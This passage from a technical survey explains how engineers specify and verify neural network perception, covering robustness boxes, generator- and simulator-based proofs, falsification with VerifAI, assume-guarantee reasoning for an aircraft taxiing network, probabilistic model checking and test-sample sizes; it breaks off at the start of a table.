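A ten-word sentence with five options for each word has 5^10, or nearly 10 million, versions. A verifier can cover them all by enclosing the vectors of each word's substitutes in a box and calculating bounds on the model's output from those boxes. The proof's value depends on the word lists, which can include substitutes that don't fit the context. "Penalty" can replace "fine" in "she paid a fine", but not in "she feels fine". Word lists also leave out most paraphrases, because people rarely rephrase a sentence one word at a time.

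The competition's text queries, called safeNLP, cover whole sentences and concern two classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other deals with medical questions. Researchers produced variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a vector, and the researchers used a 30-number version of it. They then drew the smallest box containing all the variants' vectors and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

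The two best tools settled all 1,080 queries. They proved the property in 418 cases and showed it was false in the other 662, even though the researchers had trained the classifiers to be robust in these boxes. Each classifier has only about 4,000 weights, so network size was not an obstacle.

A refuted query doesn't prove that the classifier gets any sentence wrong, because the counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not match any sentence. A proved query covers only what falls inside the box, so it doesn't apply to a paraphrase such as "Is there a human on the other end?" if Sentence-BERT places it outside. The box might also contain a sentence that means something else. The proofs start from Sentence-BERT's output, so they depend on it to place sentences with the same meaning together.

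### Regions that miss new images

Geng and colleagues call the usual practice of specifying small regions around labelled images "data as specification", and show how far those regions are from covering new images.

One example comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image of a 1 is 0.5294 away, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. But changing that training image by only 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. Any region around the training image where the network is provably correct must therefore be smaller than 0.2, so it can't include the test image. Regions around the training images covered none of the test images.

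No classifier can be robust at a distance of 0.5294 around images with different labels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every possible image lies within 0.5 of plain mid-grey. Regions of radius 0.5 around an image of a 1 and an image of an 8 would therefore both contain the same grey image, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

Regions based on real movement can be just as small. In the queries about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers in less than a microsecond.

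*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up paper, calls the usual approach "extremely overfitted", meaning it fits the known examples and little else. Geng and colleagues propose describing each digit by the network's own activity instead. They ran the training images of the digit 1 through a network and noted which neurons were active for at least 99 percent of them and which were inactive for at least 99 percent. A verifier proved that the network answers 1 for every input that produces this pattern. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 percent.

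This covers far more images, but the proof is about the network's answer rather than the digit, as with the rules Prophecy extracts. One test image labelled 7 matched a verified pattern for 1. Geng and colleagues cite it as an example of imperfect data, and they may be right that the label is wrong. But a person has to look at the image to decide, because the proof can't determine which digit the writer meant.

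*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this dependence on a single network by deriving properties from older algorithms that do the same job. This works for tasks like managing network traffic, where such algorithms exist, but not for recognising pedestrians.

### Robust but wrong

A detector that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust and invariant under every transformation, and a verifier could prove both properties almost immediately. A less extreme detector might find most people but consistently miss those in dark coats. Slightly altering an image of someone in a dark coat wouldn't change the detector's answer, so it would pass a consistency check.

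Using a label supplied by a person exposes the error, but only for images that somebody has labelled. A robustness requirement therefore has to be paired with an accuracy requirement. Kaulen's figure of 66 percent combines the two, because it counts only images that the network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly.

### Changes that people can see through

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding test. If people can still recognise the object in an altered image, the network should too. The test covers obvious changes, such as frost on the lens, that lie far outside the small regions verifiers use.

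They measure each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, towards 1, for an almost complete loss of visual information. They then define two requirements for each kind of change:

- *Correctness-preservation*: up to a limit t_c, the network must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals.
- *Prediction-preservation*: up to a limit t_p, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does under the very smallest changes.

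The second requirement needs no labels for the test images, since it compares the network's answers with each other.

Hu and colleagues set the limits by testing about 2,000 people recruited online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants said whether it showed a car. The main experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each. Five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers. The researchers then identified the amount of change at which people's performance fell significantly. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for keeping the same answer.

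Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a standard model, correctly classified 99.6 percent of the original images and 99.1 percent of the frosted ones. The accuracy of a model for smaller images fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed. These scores are high partly because the models only had to tell cars from everything else. The researchers weren't surprised by the failures, since nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

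The requirements also revealed a weakness that accuracy alone did not show. Under image compression, one of the seven models lost the second-least accuracy but was the worst at keeping its original answers.

This approach gives engineers a reason to choose a particular amount of change instead of an arbitrary ε. But the limits apply only to images similar to those in the experiment. For a collection with much lower resolution, the frost limit for correctness fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Engineers would have to repeat the experiment for pedestrians seen through a windscreen, and a fifth of a second may not be the right viewing time for a driver.

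The requirements also concern averages, which Hu and colleagues estimate by sampling rather than proving a result for every altered image. An inaccurate model can still meet the requirements. In their small example, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original images and a third of the brightened versions. Its accuracy hasn't fallen, so it satisfies correctness-preservation.

### What cheaper proofs would change

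AI systems now prove hard theorems, and they have begun to improve verifiers. The coding agent Claude Code built Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, and two researchers directed the work for about two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries, only 56 fewer than the winner.

Better provers could settle queries that now time out, and could probably handle larger networks and larger values of ε. They couldn't prove the 662 sentence properties that turned out to be false, and somebody would still have to supply the statement to be proved. A mathematician who asks an AI system to prove a conjecture has already stated it exactly, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for a detector to find the pedestrians.

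## Writing requirements over scene content instead of pixels

Most traffic rules depend on what is on the road, so engineers can't state them as robustness properties. The Virginia rule, for example, forbids accelerating towards a close vehicle. Its postcondition, that the commanded acceleration is zero or less, is easy to check. Its precondition is also exact, requiring a vehicle in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, but it refers to objects in the scene, while the software receives only colour values.

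Engineers can still write the requirement in a *semantic feature space*, which describes each input by its content, such as the distance to the car ahead. They then need a way to connect these descriptions to images. A simulator or an image generator can turn a description into images, and a trained classifier can decide whether a description fits an image.

### A simulator inside the proof

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose making a simulator part of the statement that a verifier has to prove. Let s be a list of simulator settings, such as the weather and the positions of the pedestrians. S is the set of all allowed lists, and g(s) is the image that the simulator draws from s. Their earlier formula had question marks in place of the inputs and the property. The new one has no gaps:

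∀s ∈ S: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

The inputs are now all the images the simulator can draw. Φ can refer to the pedestrians' positions because s contains them, and a pedestrian is defined as whatever the simulator draws for one.

They would also split the driving network into a perception part p, which recovers the settings from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The requirement on perception is:

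‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε, for every s ∈ S

Perception may ignore irrelevant settings, such as decoration. Engineers would have to prove this requirement only once, and could then check different reasoning parts against the traffic rules of different countries. However, Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that a single network trained for both perception and reasoning can be much more efficient.

The verifier needs both the network and the simulator as logical formulas. The team built a tool that translates networks but left translating simulators to future work. The "simulator" in their first experiment is a short script that draws white one-pixel obstacles on a small black image. The network must output "change direction" if and only if an obstacle is in the bottom half. LRI's project page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists networks trained and proved on images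 of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. There are only about 34 million black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, so a computer could test them all. More importantly, "at least one white pixel in the bottom half" is already an exact rule over pixels, so the experiment avoids the hard part of the problem. CEA List's *Trusted AI new advances in the formal validation of neural networks* (2020) still described validation on a full-scale system as the next stage.

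*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later gave guaranteed bounds for much more realistic images. It uses *Gaussian splats*, which store a three-dimensional scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs that software can learn from photographs of a real place. Given a range of camera positions and angles, the method computes a lowest and a highest value for every pixel, and guarantees that every image rendered from that range lies between them. In one example, the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways in front of a Lego bulldozer. The method handles scenes of up to 750,000 blobs.

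A verifier could use these pixel ranges as its precondition. But if it lets each pixel vary independently, the ranges also include many images the camera could never produce, and the verifier may fail to prove a true property. Each proof would also cover only the scanned place, not streets in general. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls it an open question whether such learned scenes represent the real place soundly enough for a proof.

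### Generate and Verify

To check their lane-marking network P, Serrano and colleagues replaced the simulator with a small trained generator G, which a verifier can handle like any other network. Each point c in their feature space combines the car's distance d from the marking with its angle to the marking. They trained G on 10,000 labelled images from a driving simulator, connected it to P and asked a verifier to prove:

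|P(G(c)) − d| < 0.25 metres, for every c in C

The combined network takes two numbers as input instead of 256, so the verifier has a much smaller space to search. The region C covered distances from 0.37 to 3 metres on one side of the marking and angles spanning about 11 degrees, and the team divided it into 400 cells. After 208 hours, the verifier had proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Each proved cell covers infinitely many images. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so engineers can see what kind of training image to add. Many failures occurred almost 3 metres from the marking, at positive angles.

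In the second experiment, about half of the training images had a gap in the painted line, a variation that the feature space doesn't include. The generator learned an extra coordinate for the gap's width. The verifier proved the property in only 89 of 242 cells, or 37 percent, even though the team had doubled the permitted error to half a metre.

Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that P is right about the images G produces. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, G's images scored 0.823 against the originals. The team trained G and P on the same 10,000 images, so if those images lack a certain kind of road marking, P may never have learned to handle it, and G probably can't draw it to expose the problem.

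### From a traffic rule to test images

RBT4DNN, the method of Mozumder and colleagues, uses a much larger generator and tests the driving network instead of proving anything about it. For the Virginia rule, it works as follows:

1. Write the rule in the form "If (precondition), then the component shall (postcondition)", using only terms from a fixed glossary. "Within 10 metres" is shorthand for three glossary terms: "within 4 metres", "between 4 and 7 metres" and "between 7 and 10 metres".
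2. Label the training images with these terms. The 10,885 driving images come from a simulator, and software can produce a *scene graph* for each, which lists the objects and how they relate. If the camera car is in lane 1, lane 2 is left of lane 1 and car 17 is in lane 2, a program labels car 17 "in the lane to the left".
3. Select the images whose labels satisfy the precondition, and use them to fine-tune Flux, an image generator with 12 billion weights. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a much smaller set of added weights. This took about 80 minutes per driving rule on one graphics processor.
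4. Generate 1,000 new images from the text of the precondition.
5. Run the driving network on each image and record a failure if its acceleration is above zero.

Nobody has to label the new images, because the generator is supposed to produce images that satisfy the precondition. Fine-tuning is necessary because Flux, given only the text, generated some cars driving in the wrong direction and varied the camera height.

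Other kinds of images need other labelling methods. For handwritten digits, a program measured thickness, slant and height. For photographs of animals, the team asked a *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, whether each animal had features such as feathers or hooves.

The team tested 23 requirements on four datasets. They measured realism by *Kernel Inception Distance*, which is lower when generated images are more like those in the dataset:

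| Images | Requirements | Example | Distance, Flux with text only | Distance, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 | Label a very thick 3 as 3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Faces | 6 | Detect eyeglasses on a bald person | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Driving | 7 | Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Animals | 4 | Label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird | Not reported | Not reported |

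Fine-tuning made less difference for faces, probably because Flux had already learned from a great many of them.

To estimate how often the images met their preconditions, the team trained a classifier for each glossary term. By this measure, 91.9 percent of the images met their preconditions across the 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, but only 82.3 percent did for driving alone. The classifiers wrongly rejected about 5 percent of the original driving images that met the precondition. Human labels were sometimes wrong too. The team examined ten photographs that people had labelled as showing both eyeglasses and wavy hair but the classifiers had rejected. In one, the person had no glasses, and in four, the person didn't have wavy hair.

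### What the failures revealed

The tests found failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. Some were clear errors by the network, such as missing the glasses on a face. Comparing failed and passed images suggested that the person's gender might affect the result. Other failures were more debatable. When the team tested three animal classifiers on insects, all three labelled some images as flowers, including one of a moth on a daisy.

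One driving rule required the car to slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The network broke this rule very often, but the images it failed on showed lights far down the road, so the fault was in the requirement. The team suggests that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the rule.

Another rule required the car to accelerate if its light was green and no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The team examined 30 failed images, and all 30 showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the rule didn't apply and the network hadn't broken it. Although 100 percent of the failures examined were false, the reported false-positive rate for this rule is only 11.3 percent because it is a share of all tests, including those the network passed.

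Mozumder and colleagues suspect that the generator hadn't learned to judge distance precisely, since even people find it hard to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. They fine-tuned it again without the images of vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead, and only one of 1,000 new tests failed. The tests became more reliable but covered less of the rule, which still requires the car to accelerate when another vehicle is 20 metres ahead. The team says it would ideally check generated images against a precise specification, but no such specification exists, which is the problem it set out to solve.

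### Changing details that shouldn't matter

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up method, changes features that the rule doesn't mention. It starts with 100 images for which the network obeys the rule. An image-editing model then makes ten versions of each, for example by changing the colour of the car ahead. A vision-language model compares the versions for which the network breaks the rule with the originals, looking for common changes.

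According to the team's automatic checks, 93.4 percent of the edited images still met the precondition. On average, the networks broke their requirements in 16.3 percent of tests. The driving network accelerated towards the car ahead in 39.7 percent of tests that turned the car green, compared with 11.3 percent of those that turned it blue. A network that finds big rocks in Mars rover images missed them in 2.4 percent of tests with an added dust storm, a condition absent from the original images.

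People still have to decide which features are irrelevant. The colour of the car ahead shouldn't affect whether to accelerate, but its type can. For example, a rule that forbids passing a stopped school bus no longer applies if the bus is replaced with an ordinary car.

### A classifier near the network's output

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes inputs by what the image shows rather than by pixel values. The researchers studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the car's direction at that point. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

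First, people mark which training images show a right bend. Engineers then train a small classifier h to recognise these images from the activations at a layer close to the network's output. Let n be a set of activations at that layer, and let F(n) be the output that the remaining layers compute from them. The verifier has to prove:

for every n in A: if h(n) = "right bend", then F(n) is not "far left"

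Because h and the remaining layers both start from n, the verifier can ignore all the earlier layers, which makes the proof feasible for a large network. The proof covers only activations in a set A. If A included every possible value, the verifier would find counterexamples that no road image could cause. The team therefore used the range of each neuron over the training images, sometimes adding the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car must give a warning whenever the activations leave A, because the proof no longer applies.

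Under these conditions, the team proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspect that the network itself is at fault. h was little better than chance at detecting another precondition, the presence of traffic in neighbouring lanes. The late layers had apparently lost this information because the output didn't depend on it. The method therefore works only for features that the late layers still represent, which excludes any feature that the network should use but doesn't.

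The proof also assumes that h is right about every image. To allow for errors, Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and h misses it, and they give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This probability can make the guarantee sound stronger than it is. If 2 percent of images show right bends and h misses half of them, γ is 1 percent and the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability, but it covers only half of the bends. The missed bends may also be the most dangerous, because if fog prevents the early layers from detecting a bend, both h and the steering output will probably be wrong.

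A separate network could make such shared errors less likely. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a *specification network* to define the property in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. For example, if the specification network finds a stop sign in an image, the driving network must slow the car down. They recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different designs, and suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as references.

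They tried a simpler version on traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier proved that whenever the specification network recognised its sign, the classifier gave the matching label. For handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case it finished. Even a successful proof may mean little, because a specification network that never detects a stop sign makes the property true of any driving network. The specification network therefore needs testing on labelled images first.

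In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the work of training a classifier for every concept. They map a vision network's activations to those of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, so that engineers can write properties using concepts CLIP has already learned. Any proof of these properties then depends on both CLIP and the mapping.

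### What remains uncertain after a proof

Suppose a verifier has proved that a network f meets its requirement on every image that a generator can produce, or on every image that a classifier such as h accepts. Call these images *covered*. When the car is on the road, f can break the requirement only on an image that meets the precondition but isn't covered:

Pr[precondition holds and f fails] ≤ Pr[precondition holds and the image is not covered]

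For Cheng and colleagues' method, the right-hand side is at most γ plus the probability that the activations leave A. To estimate γ, engineers must sample real images and ask people which ones show a right bend. The requirement again depends on a measured probability and human judgment, though people now have to judge only the bend, not whether the network steers correctly.

For a simulator or generator, the right-hand side is nearly as large as the probability of the precondition, because a generated image almost never matches a photograph in every colour value. Engineers could try to prove the requirement for all images within a small distance r of a generated one, as in a robustness proof. They would then have to measure how often real photographs fall within r of a generated image. Regions around training images of digits covered no test images, so r would probably have to be larger than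 current networks and verifiers allow.

A proof over generated images is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe on real roads, but failed tests are useful even if nobody can specify the generator. When the driving network accelerates towards a green car, a person can check in the image that the car is close and the scene is realistic. Generators also help test rare situations. For digits and faces, RBT4DNN used combinations of features that typically appeared in less than 1 percent of the dataset, so a random test set would contain very few of them.

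Proofs are more useful when engineers can check the simulator, generator or classifier thoroughly and use it many times. A carmaker that has compared a simulator with thousands of real photographs can use it to check every new version of its network against every rule. The comparison is easier for a single runway or warehouse than for all city streets. But the comparison holds only for the conditions in those photographs, so *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a statistical check in a new environment after the proof.

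## Placing the exact requirement on the whole system

An emergency braking system is meant to stop a car before it hits something. Engineers can write this down exactly without defining a car or a pedestrian over pixels. Seshia does so in *temporal logic*, a notation for conditions that must hold over time:

G (dist(own car, object) > Δ)

G means "at every moment", dist is the distance between the car and the object, and Δ is the smallest distance allowed. The network's inputs and outputs don't appear in the formula. A simulator records the distance throughout a drive, and a laser can measure it on a test track, so anyone can judge whether the car met the requirement. This is a *system-level requirement* because it applies to the camera, network, brakes and car together.

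The formula is only a partial specification. A car that never moves satisfies it, so engineers also need requirements such as a limit on needless braking. They also need a precondition that excludes impossible cases, since no car can keep its distance from someone who steps out half a metre in front of it.

### Which misclassifications cause a crash

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used a requirement of this kind to find dangerous errors in image classifiers. In their simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle, and the distance between them must never fall to zero. Radar covers the last 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system depends on a camera and a classifier that decides whether there is a car ahead.

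Each test has a starting speed of up to 40 miles per hour, a starting distance of up to 60 metres, and camera images of 1.8 million numbers each. Nobody could search all those images, so the researchers began without the classifier:

1. They simulated the car with a perfect classifier. It still crashed from some starting speeds and distances, and better image recognition can't prevent those crashes.
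2. They simulated it with a classifier that is always wrong. From some starting points the car stopped anyway.
3. They kept the starting points that were safe with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one. Only in this *region of uncertainty* does the classifier make the difference between stopping and crashing.
4. They looked for images in this region that a real classifier gets wrong, and simulated the whole system with them.

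For the last step, the researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its distance, its position across the road and the brightness. AlexNet, a standard classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. In one dim picture, it missed such a car 40 metres away, and the simulated car, which started at 25 miles per hour, crashed. The simulated car also crashed from 27 miles per hour with the other car 45 metres away, but it stopped in time when the researchers moved the other car to one side, where AlexNet recognised it.

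A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car at 4.88 metres. This didn't affect the outcome because the system doesn't use the classifier at that distance. An accuracy score counts the misses at 40 metres and at 4.88 metres equally, but only the miss at 40 metres can cause a crash.

### How VerifAI searches for crashes

This kind of search is called *falsification*, because it looks for a drive that breaks the requirement. VerifAI, the toolkit by Dreossi and colleagues, automates it. An engineer describes a family of scenes, with ranges for features such as positions, colours and speeds. The tool picks a scene, runs it in a simulator and scores the drive. For the distance requirement, the score is:

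ρ = the smallest value of dist(t) − Δ during the drive

A negative score means the car broke the requirement. A drive with 20 centimetres to spare scores 0.2, and one with 5 metres to spare scores 5. The tool can therefore concentrate on scenes similar to the near misses even before it finds a violation. It also has simpler search methods that ignore the score and spread the tests across the range of scenes.

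In one example, a car must change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when the estimate drops below 15 metres. The requirement sets a minimum distance from the cones and forbids overshooting the new lane. VerifAI varied the layout, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found a failure that few engineers would have thought to write a requirement about: the network couldn't detect the cones in front of an orange vehicle, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

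The same method can reveal problems that a better network wouldn't solve. The team recreated a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which stopped traffic hid a self-driving car and a turning car from each other until just before they collided. The simulations could show how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive to prevent the crash.

If VerifAI finds no crash, one may still occur in a scene it didn't try or that the simulator can't produce. Testing only a perfect classifier and an always-wrong one can also miss crashes, since a network that alternates between right and wrong answers might cause a crash that neither of them would.

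### What the rest of the system needs from the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider every possible sequence of answers from the network. They use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which divides a system into two parts, M₁ and M₂, and proves a requirement P in two steps:

1. M₁ meets P whenever the rest of the system satisfies an assumption A.
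2. M₂ satisfies A.

Together, these steps prove that the whole system meets P.

Their example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ is the camera and the network.

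In the simplest version, the aircraft has three possible positions (left, middle and right) and three possible headings. The network therefore has nine possible answers, and for each the controller orders the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. An algorithm traces every sequence of answers, removes those that could lead to a violation and keeps the rest. The result is the *weakest assumption*: the aircraft meets P if and only if the network's answers satisfy it. It gives the network different amounts of freedom in different situations:

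| True situation | Safe answers, out of nine | Commands they may produce |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, pointing straight | 9 | Any |
| Right, pointing straight | 6 | Straight or left |
| Right, pointing right | 3 | Left only |

In the last row, one of the safe answers is "middle, pointing right". The position is wrong, but the controller still turns the aircraft left, as it should. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, it has room to recover from even the worst single answer.

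Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second step of the proof infeasible. It would require an exact model of the camera and of everything it might see, as well as an analysis of the network. Engineers can still test the network against the table, using images labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading.

They can also monitor the answers while the aircraft is moving. The true position isn't available then, so the researchers derived a stricter assumption that refers only to the network's answers. For the simplest version, this assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks P. But the chance that the network violates the assumption, forcing the system to abort, approaches 1 as runs get longer, though it rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

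The monitor doesn't need the true position because the modelled aircraft starts in the middle and responds to each command in exactly one way. The network's outputs determine the commands, which determine the position. A real aircraft can skid or be pushed by the wind, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes its motion.

A *perception contract* is a similar assumption that limits how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. Engineers then prove the system safe for any estimate within the limit. As Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, network verification tools can't prove such a contract, because it concerns the true state of the world rather than the pixels. Researchers have used contracts to find the light levels and sun angles at which an automated landing system is safe.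 They start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until a contract fits the data and guarantees safety.

### Replacing the network with a table of error rates

Since real networks sometimes violate these assumptions, engineers also want to know how often the whole system will fail. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. These are the rates for the aircraft's heading:

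| True heading | Network answers "left" | "Straight" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an answer at random from the row for the true heading, and does the same for position. The controller picks a command and the aircraft moves. The probability of going from state s to state s′ is therefore:

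P(s → s′) = the sum of Pr(answer y | s) over every y whose command moves the aircraft from s to s′

A *probabilistic model checker* uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps. The table's size depends only on the number of possible states and answers, so the method works for networks of any size.

The researchers also tried rejecting suspicious images, using rules about the network's activations like the ones Prophecy finds. The system takes another picture after each rejection and aborts after too many in a row. The rules rejected 18 percent of the images. On the rest, accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 percent, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

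Error rates measured on a sample may differ from the true ones. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore give each rate a range. For a braking system, they divide the distance to the obstacle into segments and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They widen each confidence interval to allow for changes in the detection rate across the segment, which they estimate by fitting a curve to all the data. The model checker uses the least favourable rates in these ranges to find the lowest probability of avoiding a collision, and the most favourable to find the highest.

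They tested this in a driving simulator, using the object detector YOLO11 to detect a red Toyota Prius. The braking system failed to prevent a crash in 330 of 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The conservative model's calculated range agreed with this result for every confidence interval width they tried, while a model that used the measured detection rates without confidence intervals never did.

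*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* states the resulting guarantee as one probability inside another:

Pr over datasets [ Pr over drives (the drive is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability is how often the system drives safely. The outer one allows for the chance that the data was misleading. Before using the system somewhere new, engineers collect driving data there and calculate, for each state, how likely the new error rates are to fall within the old ranges. The paper recommends using the median of these probabilities, because the lowest one may only reflect a lack of data. But the median can be high even if the model is wrong about nearly half the states, and a crash may well begin in one of them.

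These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The data comes from the same distribution as the images the system will meet in use.
- The model of the controller and the vehicle covers everything they can do.
- In the method of Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection rate varies within each distance interval by no more than the fitted curve does. They report that this largely held in their tests, but leave a theoretical study for later.
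- The chance of an error depends only on the state in the model, such as the distance to the obstacle, and not on whether the network made an error a moment earlier.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for video.

### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its detector misses them in ten consecutive frames, and the detector misses them in any given frame with probability 0.01. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. If the misses always coincide, the probability is 0.01, or one crash in every 100 encounters, even though the detector's accuracy on single frames is still 99 percent.

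To see what lies between, let r be the probability that the detector misses a frame after missing the one before. If r stays the same throughout, the probability of ten misses is 0.01 × r⁹:

| r | Probability of ten misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 0.00002 | 1 in 51,200 encounters |
| 0.9 | 0.0039 | 1 in 258 encounters |
| 1 (always coincide) | 0.01 | 1 in 100 encounters |

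Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the first and last rows, but a test on separate photographs can't show where. At ten frames a second, ten frames last only one second, so r may well be high.

Engineers can include a shared cause of errors in the model if they know about it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for lighting. TaxiNet gets the heading right in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones, so they made a separate table of error rates for each. They then calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line in 40 steps, for an aircraft that almost always starts on the line and pointing straight:

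| Lighting in the model | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the risk engineers would calculate from a single table for all the images. This figure greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark, but it is close to the average risk. The published accuracies imply that about 43 percent of the images were bright. If the same share of runs were bright and the rest dark, the average risk would be about 33 percent. TaxiNet makes so many errors that assuming independence changes this average little. The assumption matters far more when single errors are rare and a crash requires many of them, as with the ten missed frames.

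Watson and colleagues also bound the probability of failure when the order in which the conditions will occur is unknown. Suppose each stretch of driving has a failure probability of at most ε from any allowed starting condition, and ends in an allowed condition if it doesn't fail. Then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.01 and ten stretches, this bound is 9.6 percent. The stretches don't have to be independent, but the model of each stretch must correctly describe how errors occur within it.

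Separate tables help only with causes that engineers have listed, and engineers could easily forget dark coats or a dirty lens. They can avoid listing causes by measuring failures over whole sequences, as SMIRK's developers did with runs of five images. But ten frames of the same pedestrian then count as one test instead of ten, so engineers need many more encounters with pedestrians.

### What the network still has to achieve

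The system-level requirement gives engineers a reason to care about some errors more than others, and it can also justify the error rate they tolerate. SMIRK's figure of 93 percent came from an example in a guidance document. With a model of the whole system, engineers can instead start from an acceptable crash rate and work backwards to the error rate.

Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that takes the requirement on the system and a description of the controller, and calculates what the perception component must achieve. A strict obligation may be unrealistic, so engineers can instead set a minimum probability that the system meets its requirement. The obligation on the perception component is then a table of error rates. Engineers still need labelled images to check this probabilistic requirement. The requirement on the car does not define a pedestrian, but whoever labels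 the images must still decide what counts as one.

Many uses of language models have no comparable safety condition. For the component that labels messages as threats, a system-level requirement that every threat reach a moderator within an hour would still depend on the undefined word "threat". If a model summarises a contract, any harm depends on what the reader believes and does next, and nobody can model a reader as precisely as a braking car. Exact system-level requirements are easier to write when a language model controls equipment. For example, engineers can require a heating system to keep a room between 18 and 24 degrees, whatever text the model produces.

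## How a success-rate requirement is tested

A success-rate requirement limits how often a component may fail on inputs from a distribution D. Engineers test it by sampling inputs from D, checking each output with the oracle and counting the failures. A short run of successes is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that a component with a failure rate of 1 percent still has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 independent tests, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

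### How many tests are enough

Suppose a component fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, engineers choose n so that this chance is at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

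| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
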